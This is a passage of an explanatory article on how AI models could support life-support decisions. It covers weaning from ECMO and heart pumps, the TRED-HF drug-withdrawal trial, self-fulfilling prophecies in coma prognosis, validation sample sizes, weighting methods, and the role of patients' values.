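| 57 | Under 2 litres a minute for at least an hour | Alive at 30 days without more ECMO, a transplant or an implanted pump | 63% |
| 46, Taiwan | 0.5 litres a minute for 5 minutes | Alive at 48 hours without more mechanical support | 61% |
| 92, South Korea | 30–50% flow for 15 minutes | No more mechanical support within 30 days | 70% |

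We can't tell from the success rates which test is best, because the patients and definitions differ. Hospitals also disagree about how strong the heart must be. *Ultrasound Assessment in Cardiogenic Shock Weaning* suggests trying to wean patients when the left side of the heart pumps out more than 35% of its blood with each beat, but notes that other studies accept 20 to 25%. If a score were trained at hospitals that wait for 35%, its predictions for patients at 25% would be based on little evidence.

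A patient who fails one test may still come off the equipment later. In the study of 57 patients, seven had a second test after failing the first, and three of them then came off successfully. After a failure, an advisor should suggest what to treat and when to test again. Labelling the patient "unable to wean" after one failed test could push the team towards withdrawal.

Current AI models for ECMO have had little validation. *A Deep Learning Framework for Predicting Patient Decannulation* describes CEVVO, which predicts whether a patient can leave veno-venous ECMO, the kind that supports only the lungs. It uses clinical records and continuous data from the machine to produce a daily score, which doctors could use to decide when to try weaning. The researchers developed it with 118 patients at one New York centre and tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the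 patients and testing on the rest. This helps detect whether a model has memorised its data, but it doesn't show whether the score works in another hospital.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on the records of 379 patients to choose the power level of a temporary heart pump, which doctors insert through a blood vessel. The pump's manufacturer suggests lowering the power two levels at a time and checking the patient after each step. Training rewarded the software for good blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, and for lowering support while the patient was stable. It penalized abrupt changes and choices unlike those in the records.

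Tumay and colleagues tested the software in a simulator built from the same records. Over six simulated hours, the software scored 0.69 for the patient's condition, compared with 0.56 for the doctors' choices. But the records contained few unstable patients on low support, so the simulator is least reliable where weaning goes wrong. Six hours of good readings also don't show whether a patient would survive without the pump. The team plans to have intensive care doctors review its measures of stability. The pump company Abiomed partly funded the work.

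These models may become useful for suggesting when to test a patient on less support. As with breathing trials, the bar for that test can be lower than for removing the equipment.

### Stable because of the treatment

Long-term heart-failure drugs are not strictly life support, because missing them seldom kills within days. But a trial of stopping them provides unusually clear evidence on how reliably a patient's good condition during treatment shows that they can do without it.

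*Withdrawal of pharmacological treatment for heart failure* (Halliday, Wassall and colleagues, 2019) reports the TRED-HF trial. Its 51 patients had once had dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart is enlarged and pumps weakly. When the trial began, they had no symptoms, a heart of normal size and near-normal blood tests. Their hearts pumped out at least 50% of the blood they held with each beat, up from less than 40% when they were ill. The researchers randomly assigned 25 patients to come off their drugs in steps over up to 16 weeks and 26 to keep taking them.

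Within six months, 11 of the 25 patients who stopped treatment (44%) had relapsed, compared with none of those who continued. Almost all of those who had continued then tried stopping too, and nine relapsed. Only half of the 50 patients who tried stopping completed six months without restarting treatment.

Most of the 20 relapses caused no obvious symptoms. Two patients became breathless on moderate exertion and one had swelling from fluid. Planned heart scans and blood tests revealed most of the relapses. Only nine patients crossed the blood-test limit, so software that relied on that limit alone would have missed the other 11. Nobody died, and after restarting treatment, 17 of the 20 patients' hearts again pumped out more than 50% of their blood with each beat.

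The risk of relapse continued after six months. *Long-term follow-up of the TRED-HF trial* reports that 33 of the 51 patients had relapsed over a median follow-up of six years. Thirteen of the 33 relapsed for the first time after the trial, including seven who had restarted treatment at low intensity.

A model trained on treated patients can easily misclassify this kind of remission as recovery. Suppose a developer collects records of 1,000 people who take heart-failure drugs and have normal scans, and 20 of them get worse within six months. A well-calibrated model would predict an average risk of 2%. That is the risk if they *continue* the drugs, so it doesn't show that they can safely stop. If 40% would relapse without treatment, stopping it for everyone would lead to about 400 relapses instead of 20.

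Testing the model on another 1,000 treated patients wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its prediction would be right again. The model doesn't estimate *d*, the chance in the earlier formula that a patient needs the treatment. The developer needs data on similar patients who stopped, preferably from a randomised trial, because patients whose doctors chose to stop the drugs may differ from the rest. They may have been unusually well, or they may have been dying.

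A model could make the same mistake with blood-pressure drugs. Jeon's patients had all been stable on both drugs, yet 58 of the 78 had low pressure during weaning. A mean pressure of 75 on a high dose of norepinephrine doesn't mean the same as 75 on almost none, so a model needs the dose as well as the reading.

In TRED-HF, the number of heart-failure drugs patients took may have predicted relapse better than the condition of their hearts. Among patients taking one or two drugs, 5 of 26 relapsed, compared with 15 of 24 taking three or four. How well the heart pumped at the start didn't clearly predict relapse, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful link. These comparisons are exploratory.

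The cause of the heart failure might also matter. *HER-SAFE study design* describes a trial of stopping heart drugs in people whose hearts were weakened by a cancer treatment and then recovered. Stopping the heart drugs may be safer for these people because the cause is gone once the cancer treatment ends. But of the eight people in TRED-HF whose heart failure had a potentially reversible cause, such as heavy drinking, three relapsed.

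For patients like those in TRED-HF, an advisor shouldn't suggest stopping just because the scan is normal. If a patient still wants to stop, perhaps because of side effects or a planned pregnancy, the advisor can help schedule gradual dose reductions and repeated scans, with thresholds for restarting treatment much like those for dialysis. The plan should include indefinite monitoring, even after a good scan, as Halliday and colleagues recommend for such patients.

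### Three implanted devices, three different acts

A hospital might file a defibrillator, a pacemaker and a heart pump under "cardiac devices", but switching them off has very different effects.

| Device | What it does | What happens when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm | Nothing at first, but a later dangerous rhythm may be fatal |
| Pacemaker in a dependent patient | Triggers heartbeats that the heart can't reliably produce itself | The heart may slow severely or stop, and the patient may die quickly |
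| Heart pump | Moves blood for a failing heart | Circulation may fail, and death usually follows within a day |

A defibrillator can give a dying patient painful shocks that no longer help. Switching it off doesn't cause immediate death, and *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* attributes the eventual death to the underlying disease. A pacemaker usually causes no pain and seldom prolongs dying, so *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* says there is no need to switch it off when a patient wants only comfort care. If one device does both jobs, staff should normally turn off the shocks and leave the pacing on. If an advisor suggested only "deactivate device", staff might stop the pacing too and cause a death that nobody intended.

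Not everyone with a pacemaker depends on it to stay alive. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* explains that in disease of the heart's natural pacemaker, the device mainly relieves symptoms such as fainting. When the electrical link between the heart's upper and lower chambers fails badly, a pacemaker can prevent sudden death. An American expert statement supports a patient's right to have a pacemaker or defibrillator switched off, even if the patient isn't dying. There is less agreement in Europe about pacemakers, and German law remains unsettled.

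Switching off an implanted heart pump is closer to withdrawing a ventilator. Ethicists widely accept it when it reflects the patient's wishes, but doctors may hesitate to do it. *Depression and Suicidality in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Devices* describes a 2025 experiment by Fried and colleagues in which clinicians read invented cases. The clinicians considered switching off a pump more ethically complex than stopping dialysis, and they were less willing to honour a patient's request for it.

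A prediction of recovery can't settle any of these requests. If a patient asks to have a device switched off, the advisor should identify which of its functions the patient wants to stop and ask a specialist to check how much the heart depends on that function. The patient and the team need the specialist's answer before anyone changes a setting.

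## How far can a prediction that a patient will not recover be trusted?

A prediction that a patient won't recover after a cardiac arrest is fairly reliable if at least three days have passed, the sedatives have worn off and two or more different tests support it. Otherwise it is much less reliable, because many of the patients whose records it is based on died after doctors withdrew their life support, so their deaths don't show that they couldn't have recovered. Software trained on those records can be badly wrong and still look accurate when its developer tests it.

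### How a prediction of death comes true

Suppose a hospital has treated 100 comatose patients with the same bad sign on a brain scan. Doctors withdrew life support from 80 of them, and all 80 died. The other 20 stayed on life support, and 4 recovered. A model trained on these records would estimate a 4% chance of recovery, although 20% of the patients kept on life support recovered.

This is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, because a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. The effect can grow. If doctors believe the 4% figure and withdraw support from 90 of the next 100 patients, and a fifth of the remaining 10 recover, the new recorded recovery rate will be 2%, even though the injury is no more deadly than before.

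Testing on more patients from the same hospital wouldn't expose the problem, just as it wouldn't have for the earlier model for heart-failure drugs. That model had the opposite fault, because it learned only what happens when treatment continues.

The comatose woman's 4% could be this kind of number. At the earlier threshold of 10%, chances of 4% and 20% lead to opposite advice.

The 20% recovery rate applies to the other 80 patients only if their average chance of recovery was the same as that of the 20 who stayed on life support. That might be true if the decisions had depended only on the families' religion. But doctors usually withdraw support from the patients who look worst. If the 80 had a 5% chance, 4 of them would have recovered with continued support. Together with the 4 who recovered among the 20, that makes 8% of all 100 patients.

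The 20 must also have had full treatment, and researchers must have followed them long enough to see late recoveries. *Burying our mistakes* notes that patients may go without brain surgery or pressure monitoring when doctors expect a poor outcome. It also reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, so this problem affects most of the data.

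Patient records also reflect how often each hospital withdraws life support. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes machine-learning models built to predict withdrawal in 155,639 patients from an American trauma databank. Doctors withdrew support from 32,385 of them, half within about 46 hours. The strongest predictors were the patient's age, their level of consciousness in the emergency department and how often the hospital withdrew support overall. A model that predicted death from the same records could therefore estimate different chances of survival for two people with identical injuries because one hospital withdraws support more often than the other.

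Kusterbeck also describes the ICH score, which grades the severity of bleeding in the brain. Its creators have discouraged doctors from using it to predict individual patients' outcomes, but some still do. Among 12,426 stroke patients, withdrawal of life support was more common when the score was higher. This doesn't prove that the score caused any withdrawals, since doctors can see that bleeding is severe without calculating the score.

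### How many patients might have recovered?

Researchers have asked experts to judge how patients who died after life support was withdrawn would have done if it had continued. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (2025), studied 2,391 patients at one centre in Pittsburgh who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 became brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive.

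The other 1,431 died with their prospects uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because unrecorded decisions may have limited their treatment. Thirty-eight specialists reviewed the 1,431 cases in groups of three or four. Each specialist independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital if treatment had continued.

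| Chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts disagreed | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The paper's main finding is that 64% of these patients had some potential to recover, meaning that at least one expert gave them at least a 1% chance. But if three experts each had an independent 20% chance of being too optimistic about a patient, at least one would be too optimistic in 49% of cases. The median estimate was no higher than 1%.

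The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to make prognoses without seeing what happens when treatment continues. They did give a chance of recovery above 25% to each of 30 survivors whose cases the researchers had mixed in, but they saw those patients' information up to discharge, which probably made the cases easier to judge.

The study's timings are more worrying than its estimates. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke did so more than 91 hours after it.

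Other researchers have compared patients who died after withdrawal with similar patients who stayed on support. They usually match patients by *propensity score*, the estimated chance that doctors would withdraw support from someone with the same recorded characteristics. An earlier study, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, used records of 2,688 cardiac arrest patients from 24 hospitals. Doctors withdrew support from 459 of them within three days, and all 459 died. Among patients without early withdrawal, 43% had a good neurological outcome, but only 21% of those who resembled the 459 did. The researchers estimated that 19% of the 459, or about 87 people, would have had a good outcome. Matching halved the estimated share who would have had a good outcome, and matching on more characteristics might have reduced it further.

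*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined withdrawals after the first three days. The researchers matched as many as they could of 497 patients from two large international trials with patients from South Korean and Italian hospitals that seldom or never withdraw support. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities at six months. The researchers also counted how many of the signs of severe brain damage listed in European guidelines each patient had.

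| Matched patients who stayed on support | Good outcome | Alive with a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, two or more bad signs | 0 of 133 | 20 of 133 (15%) |
| Italy, two or more bad signs | 0 of 69 | 17 of 69 (25%) |
| Korea, any number of signs | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 of 298 (14%) |
| Italy, any number of signs | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 of 166 (22%) |

The overall figures of 18% and 26% combine patients with very different outcomes. In the larger Korean comparison, 150 of the 298 patients had at least two bad signs, and none of them did well. Of the other 148, 55 (37%) did well, and the same calculation for Italy gives 46%. Yet 194 of the 497 patients whose doctors withdrew support (about 39%) had fewer than two recorded bad signs, though some of those decisions were partly about other illnesses.

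### Recovery after a head injury

Recovery from a severe head injury can take much longer, which makes early predictions riskier. Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used data from TRACK-TBI, a study of head injuries at 18 American trauma centres. Doctors had withdrawn support from 90 patients, half of them within 5.4 days. Sanders could match 80 of these with patients who stayed on support. Of the 56 matched patients who stayed on support and had a known outcome at six months, 31 had died.

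The paper reports that more than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence. Mass General Brigham's press release, *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024), puts the figure at more than 40%. Both percentages leave out the patients who died. Of all 56 patients, roughly 14 to 20% regained at least partial independence, which is the more useful figure for a family deciding in the first week.

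Among the matched patients whose characteristics made withdrawal most likely, nobody was partly independent at six months, but two were by one year. Ten of the 90 patients had no match, probably because few people with injuries as severe as theirs stay on support. The study therefore provides little evidence about the worst cases.

A later study in Pittsburgh followed more than 500 patients with severe head injuries for up to two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months were at least partly independent by the end, according to *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a summary from UPMC, the hospital group where the study took place. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, says that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, but that doctors often withdraw life support within three days.

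UPMC went further in a news release, saying that more than one in three patients could have achieved partial independence if their support had continued. The follow-up figures alone don't establish this, because patients who are still dependent at three months have already survived a period in which many others died.

The study also found that some patients became independent although IMPACT, a standard prediction model for head injuries, had put them at high risk of a poor outcome. Such recoveries can happen even when the model is accurate, because about one in ten patients with a 90% risk should do well. But the model can't identify which patients those will be, and its developers meant it for planning research, not for deciding whose treatment to stop.

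### When matched patients differ

Matching can balance only what someone recorded. Suppose 100 patients died after withdrawal, and 20 of 100 matched patients who stayed on life support recovered. This suggests that 20 of the patients who died would have recovered too. But suppose doctors had noticed a bad sign that isn't in the data, and that 70 of the patients who died had it, compared with 30 of their matches. If only 2% of people with the sign recover, about 28% of the matches without it must have recovered. At those rates, about 10 of the 100 patients who died would have recovered, not 20.

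The comparison by Lagebrant and colleagues may have a similar gap, because it didn't match patients on how long they stayed unconscious. Half of the withdrawals came more than 143 hours after the arrest, and a patient still in a coma after six days has worse prospects than one who woke on day four. Korean and Italian patients who woke early could therefore make the loss look larger than it was.

Differences between patients who died after withdrawal and their matches can also hide how many of those who died would have recovered. Abboud and colleagues reviewed 81 studies of withdrawal after severe brain injury. In most of those that examined race, doctors withdrew support more often from White patients, and in one, they did so more often from patients from wealthier neighbourhoods. If wealthier patients also get better rehabilitation, the patients who died might have recovered more often than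 their matches.

The estimates for cardiac arrest cluster around one in five, and an older study cited by NEJM Journal Watch estimated 16%. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the studies used similar methods and could share the same error. Still, only a very large unrecorded difference could explain the whole gap among patients with few bad signs.

### What doctors check before predicting

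In its 2025 guideline, which follows the European one, Resuscitation Council UK tells doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before predicting the outcome. If the patient is still unconscious then and nothing else explains it, a poor outcome is likely when at least two of the guideline's six signs are present.

| Test | Bad sign | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Pupils don't react to light and eyes don't blink when touched | 72 hours or later |
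| Observation | Prolonged, repeated muscle jerks (status myoclonus) | Within 72 hours |
| Nerve signals | A pulse to a nerve in the arm produces no response on either side of the brain | 24 hours or later |
| Brainwaves (EEG) | Almost flat, or bursts of activity between flat stretches | After 24 hours |
| Blood | Over 60 micrograms per litre of neuron-specific enolase, which damaged nerve cells release | At 48 or 72 hours |
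| CT or MRI scan | Widespread damage from lack of oxygen | Repeat CT at 72–96 hours if the first was clear |

Two tests are much better than one only if they don't give wrong results for the same reason. Suppose each test gives a false bad sign in 5% of patients who would recover. If the errors are unrelated, both tests will be wrong in 0.25% of those patients. If a lingering sedative causes all the errors in both, they will be wrong together in 5%, and the second test adds nothing. Sedatives can suppress both reflexes and brainwaves, so doctors have to rule out their effects before relying on either. In a chart from the American Heart Association (2025), bursts of brainwaves between flat stretches count as a bad sign at 72 hours only if the patient is free of sedation.

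An AI advisor should not count ten measurements as ten pieces of evidence if they all depend on whether the patient is sedated. If the drug chart shows a recent dose of a sedative, or if the patient has failing kidneys or a failing liver that could slow the drug's removal, the advisor should ask for a repeat examination before it gives a prognosis.

The advisor should also look for signs that the patient may recover. The American Heart Association's guideline, *Part 11* (2025), now includes them. The chart lists a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges, a normal enolase level and an arm or leg that pulls away from pain. Wrongly predicting recovery usually does less harm than wrongly ruling it out, so the British guideline accepts less accurate tests for predicting recovery.

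Waiting doesn't help much if the tests remain unclear. Lagebrant and colleagues split the withdrawals of life support at the median time of 143 hours. In the later group, 54% of patients had two or more bad signs, compared with 71% in the earlier group. The patients matched to the later group also did better, with good outcomes in 23 to 30%, compared with 10 to 15% of those matched to the earlier group. Doctors had probably waited because the signs were unclear, then withdrawn life support because the patient hadn't woken.

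These rules apply to coma after a cardiac arrest. Kusterbeck reports that American guidelines for bleeding in the brain advise against withdrawing life support in at least the first 48 hours. Mass General Brigham says there are no guidelines or precise algorithms for predicting who is likely to recover from a severe head injury. An advisor shouldn't apply the cardiac arrest rules to a patient with a head injury.

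### How many patients does it take to rule out a 1% error?

If researchers report that no patient with a certain sign recovered, the strength of that evidence depends on how many patients they observed. When the true chance of recovery is *p*, the chance of seeing no recoveries among *n* patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a 1% recovery rate with 95% confidence, 0.99ⁿ has to fall below 5%, which takes 299 patients. If one patient recovers, ruling out that rate takes 473 patients.

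| Patients who stayed on support, with no recoveries | Highest plausible recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 87 (Italy, two or more bad signs) | 3.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 326 (Korea, two or more bad signs) | 0.9% |
| 413 (Italy and Korea together) | 0.7% |

The Italian and Korean rows include every patient with two or more signs in the data of Lagebrant and colleagues, matched or not. They are good evidence for the two-sign rule, but 355 of the 413 patients died even though formal withdrawal was rare or absent, and Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors in such places may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect a poor outcome.

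Only patients who stayed on support count towards the 299. If doctors withdraw support from 80% of patients with a given sign, a developer needs about 1,500 such patients to find 299 who stayed on it. Those 299 might still differ from the patients whose support was withdrawn.

Developers may instead give a *false positive rate*, the share of recovering patients for whom the model predicted a poor outcome. Withdrawal distorts this as well. Suppose 100 patients would recover if support continued, and a model wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 5 of them. If doctors withdraw support from 4 of those 5, the records will show 96 recoveries, only one of which the model got wrong. The false positive rate will seem to be about 1% when it is 5%.

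To rule out a 1% false positive rate, a developer must test the model on 299 patients who recovered and find no wrong predictions. At the Pittsburgh centre, 620 patients woke and went home or to further care in twelve and a half years, so one large hospital would need about six years to collect enough. The developer must also fix the model's cut-off before the test, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can remove every error by setting it just beyond the worst score of any patient who recovered.

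A hospital buying an AI model that predicts coma outcomes should ask how many patients in the test recovered, how many of the patients it predicted would not recover were kept on life support, and what the upper limit of its error rate is. A model that made no errors in 40 patients could still be wrong about one patient in 14.

### Can developers repair the training data?

A developer can leave out patients whose doctors withdrew support, count them all as having poor outcomes, or try to estimate how they would have done if support had continued. *Inverse probability weighting* makes that estimate by giving extra weight to patients who stayed on support despite a high chance of withdrawal.

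For example, suppose a hospital has 50 patients with moderate brain injuries and 50 with severe ones. It continues support for 40 of the moderate group, of whom 16 recover, and for 10 of the severe group, of whom 1 recovers. Leaving out the patients whose support was withdrawn gives a recovery rate of 17 in 50, or 34%. Counting them as poor outcomes gives 17%. With weighting, each moderate patient who continued counts as 1.25 patients and each severe one as 5, which gives 16 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 25 recoveries in 100, or 25%. This estimate is correct if, within each group, withdrawal was unrelated to a patient's prospects. It also depends heavily on one patient, since a second recovery in the severe group would raise it to 30%.

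In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2025), Healy, Edlow and Bodien compared these methods on simulated patients with head injuries. They created 10,000 sets of 500 patients, in which 27.5% would have had a good outcome if nobody had withdrawn support. They then varied the reason for withdrawal and checked how close each method's estimate came to 27.5%.

| Reason for withdrawal | Leave out | Count as poor | Weight |
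|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would do badly anyway | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Age | 30.0% | 22.4% | 27.5% |
| Six recorded factors | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| One unrecorded factor | 30.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| Recorded and unrecorded factors | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

Weighting worked best when withdrawal depended on recorded factors, and it was only slightly off in the last row, which Healy and colleagues consider closest to reality. But if doctors had perfectly identified the patients who would do badly, weighting overstated recovery by more than seven percentage points. Software corrected by weighting could then encourage needless life support.

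The simulation can't show which row describes a real hospital. Its unrecorded factor was also no stronger than any of the recorded ones, and a doctor's overall impression might matter much more. Healy and colleagues measured errors in an average, but a family needs to know whether one patient's chance of recovery is 0.5% or 5%. Weighting is least reliable for patients with such low chances, because so few of them stay on support. If no patient with a certain combination of signs stays on support, there is no one to give extra weight to.

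Without assumptions about which patients who died might have recovered, we may learn very little from the data. When Elmer and colleagues counted every uncertain death as a possible good outcome, the share of good outcomes in their cohort rose from 26% to 86%. Expert estimates can narrow that range, and Elmer and colleagues suggest using the most optimistic and most pessimistic experts to set its limits. A developer should treat these estimates as opinions and keep them separate from observed recoveries.

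Data from places where withdrawal is rare are the most convincing check, because researchers can see what happens to patients who elsewhere would have died after life support was withdrawn. These data don't apply perfectly to other places. The Korean patients were younger on average than the trial patients whose life support was withdrawn (57 against 65, among those with two or more signs), and far fewer had an arrest presumed to be caused by a heart problem. A developer could use such data to test whether the model's most pessimistic predictions are accurate, and recalibrate the model before using it elsewhere.

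These repairs all require records that show each withdrawal of life support. A developer who has such records should run the model under several assumptions and report the range of results. If a patient's chance of recovery is estimated at 3% under one reasonable assumption and 15% under another, showing only "4%" would be misleading.

### A prognosis without a recommendation

Recent cardiac arrest trials offer a useful pattern for AI. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a trial of a planned 3,500 patients. An experienced physician assesses each patient who is still unconscious in intensive care 72 hours after entering the trial, without knowing which treatment the patient received. The physician gives a prognosis under the European guidelines but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life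 support.

Until that assessment, the treating team is not allowed to withdraw support on the grounds that it expects a poor neurological outcome. It may withdraw support earlier only if it learns of an advance directive or an advanced illness, such as widespread cancer, that rules out further treatment, or if organ failure is irreversible and continuing treatment would be unethical.

The physician is not told which treatment the patient received so that the trial stays fair, and an AI advisor could use a similar safeguard. It should make its prognosis without seeing how often the hospital withdraws life support, the patient's insurance, any do-not-resuscitate order, or notes in which the team has given up hope. Otherwise it may repeat the doctors' opinion and appear to confirm it independently. Its output should list the signs it relied on, the estimated chance of recovery with its range,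 and the number of similar patients who stayed on life support.

Leaving out a recommendation also fits the British guideline, under which doctors should discuss withdrawal separately from neurological prognosis because age, other illnesses and the patient's preferences matter too. But leaving it out doesn't guarantee caution. In the two trials that supplied the 497 patients whose life support was withdrawn, too, a physician who didn't know which treatment the patient had received gave the prognosis, and the treating doctor still made the final decision.

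Even a reliable estimate of a 1% chance of recovery doesn't settle whether to continue life support, because people will disagree about whether withdrawing it from a patient who would have recovered is 99 times as bad as continuing it for one who would not. Elmer and colleagues chose 1% because an earlier survey of medical professionals and others had found it clinically relevant, and they accept that families can properly choose withdrawal when recovery is possible. Their experts also counted patients as recovered if they would be awake but dependent on others, an outcome some people would refuse.

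Patients kept on life support may survive without recovering. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 23% of the patients who had two or more bad signs and whose life support was withdrawn would have survived if it had continued, all of them with a poor outcome. A family told only the chance of recovery would not learn that this outcome is much more likely.

The 71-year-old woman has been in a coma for six days, so she is past the 72-hour minimum. If she has two or more of the six signs and no sedative in her body, her chance of living independently is probably below 1%, and the software's 4% is too high. If she has one sign or none, her chance could be well above 10%. Her sons need to know which case applies before anyone shows them a percentage.

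## What can an AI say when the decision turns on the patient's wishes?

An AI advisor can estimate how likely each outcome is, find what the patient has said about those outcomes, and show how its advice depends on what she would accept. It can't reliably work out what she would accept. The systems that come closest either predict what doctors would choose or give answers that change with the wording of the question.

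### Why a perfect forecast isn't enough

Suppose the software could predict with certainty that the 71-year-old woman would wake in a month, recognise her sons, and need help with washing, dressing and eating for the rest of her life. Someone would still have to judge whether that life would be acceptable to her, because some people would be glad of those years and others would dread them.

When the forecast is uncertain, the patient's values affect her chance of an acceptable recovery, because they determine which outcomes count as acceptable. Her 4% chance is for independent living only. Suppose there is a further 15% chance that she would wake but depend on others. If she would accept that life too, her chance of an acceptable recovery is 19%, which is above the earlier threshold of 10%, and life support should continue.

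Her sons may not be sure whether she would accept depending on others. If *p* is the probability that she would, her chance of an acceptable recovery is 4% + *p* × 15%, which reaches 10% when *p* is 40%. This leaves out the value of waiting and the harm of surviving in a state she would hate. Counting that harm would raise the 40% threshold. Her sons only need to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold, even if they don't know her exact wishes.

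Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says in Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025) that doctors can't decide what they ought to do from a survival chance below 5% alone. She would view those odds differently for the victim of a violent assault than for someone who has been ill for years and doesn't want to go through it again.

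### Three meanings of "futile"

Doctors often call a treatment futile when they think it should stop, but they can mean different things by it. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) review these meanings and ask what AI could add to each.

A treatment may be *too unlikely to work*. Some doctors want a numerical cut-off, such as a 1% or 0.1% chance of recovery. Prince and colleagues object that any cut-off is arbitrary, and that a patient facing certain death may reasonably want to take a very small chance. They think AI could estimate the chance more accurately, but they leave the cut-off to people. Accurate estimates matter most for patients with very low chances, but they are also hardest to make for these patients, because self-fulfilling prophecies distort their records.

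A treatment may work and still not be worth having. For example, an operation might clear a blocked bowel in a patient who is permanently unconscious. In such cases an AI could set out the patient's goals, her prognosis and the points on which her family and doctors disagree. A good forecast might bring a son who expects a full recovery closer to doctors who expect none, but it won't help two sons who accept the forecast and disagree about whether their mother would want to live in a nursing home.

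Some software goes further and is designed to settle disputes about values. Prince and colleagues describe Family Winner, a program for divorcing couples. Each person assigns a number to every disputed item, and the program proposes a division. Critics object that this reduces feelings to arithmetic. The method also fits divorce better than intensive care, because relatives who disagree about keeping a patient on a ventilator can't trade items the way a divorcing couple can.

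Finally, a treatment may be *too costly*, either in money or because another patient needs the bed. Prince and colleagues cite research showing that doctors sometimes tell families a treatment is futile when the real reason is its cost. An AI that reported cost separately would make that reason harder to hide. But Prince and colleagues know of no model that predicts both a treatment's cost and its benefit.

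One proposed method is to rank patients by cost and by chance of success, then multiply the two ranks. This could give badly wrong results. If one patient's treatment costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of success, and another's costs $50,001 and has a 50% chance, each patient ranks first on one measure and second on the other, so they tie. Another measure, cost divided by expected years of good-quality life, avoids that problem but can still disadvantage groups whose health is worse because they have had poorer care. Removing race or sex from the data doesn't fully solve this, because other facts in the record can stand in for them.

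Prince and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could survey local people and then use AI to judge whether a family's request is reasonable by comparing it with the range of local views. This might show that doctors' views differ from those of the people they treat. But an unusual request isn't necessarily unreasonable. An Orthodox Jewish family in a mostly secular town could hold a view that is rare in the town but normal in their own community.

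An AI advisor should avoid the word "futile" because it can mean "she has about a 1% chance of waking", "she would wake but need constant care" or "another patient needs this bed". Each of these claims calls for a different reply. The third should not be part of a forecast for one patient unless the hospital has openly decided to ration.

### A model of what doctors would do

Researchers in Amsterdam have built a tool specifically for decisions to continue or withdraw life support. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) used a choice experiment, a method economists developed to study consumer preferences. The method uses doctors' choices to work out how much each factor counts, without asking them to explain their reasons.

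The researchers invited 75 intensive care doctors and trainees at two hospitals, and 36 completed the experiment. Each read 25 invented cases and chose to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The cases varied in twelve factors:

- the patient's age, frailty and life expectancy before admission
- whether the patient was getting worse or just not improving, how much they were suffering, and how much longer they would need intensive care
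- the expected damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestion
- whether the patient or family thought the expected disabilities would be "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable"

Age could affect the choice most, followed by the patient's or family's values, then heart and lung damage and frailty. The expected length of stay had no clear effect, although doctors had said in the planning sessions that it would matter. This is a good reason to use the method, since people don't always know what affects their decisions.

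The model scores each option by adding up the weights of the factors, with withdrawal fixed at zero. The predicted share of doctors choosing an option is e^score divided by the sum of e^score for all three options. Thoral and colleagues published the weights, so anyone can try a case. The table below uses a patient somewhat like the comatose woman. Before this illness, the patient was mildly frail and had a life expectancy of more than five years. She isn't improving, but her suffering is limited and she should leave intensive care within weeks. The doctors expect tube feeding, mild heart trouble and severe disability from brain damage.

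| Age and values entered | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, disability possibly acceptable | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| 70, disability most likely unacceptable | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| 40, disability most likely unacceptable | 67% | 25% | 8% |

Changing the answer about her values raises the predicted share for withdrawal from 10% to 61%. That answer usually comes from relatives, who may be wrong, and the form has no option for "we don't know". In the third row, being 30 years younger more than cancels the effect of her values. Doctors may hope that a younger patient will adapt to disability, or feel that she has more to lose. The model can't show which, and it gives every 15-year step in age the same effect, although the doctors' choices suggested that the effect varies.

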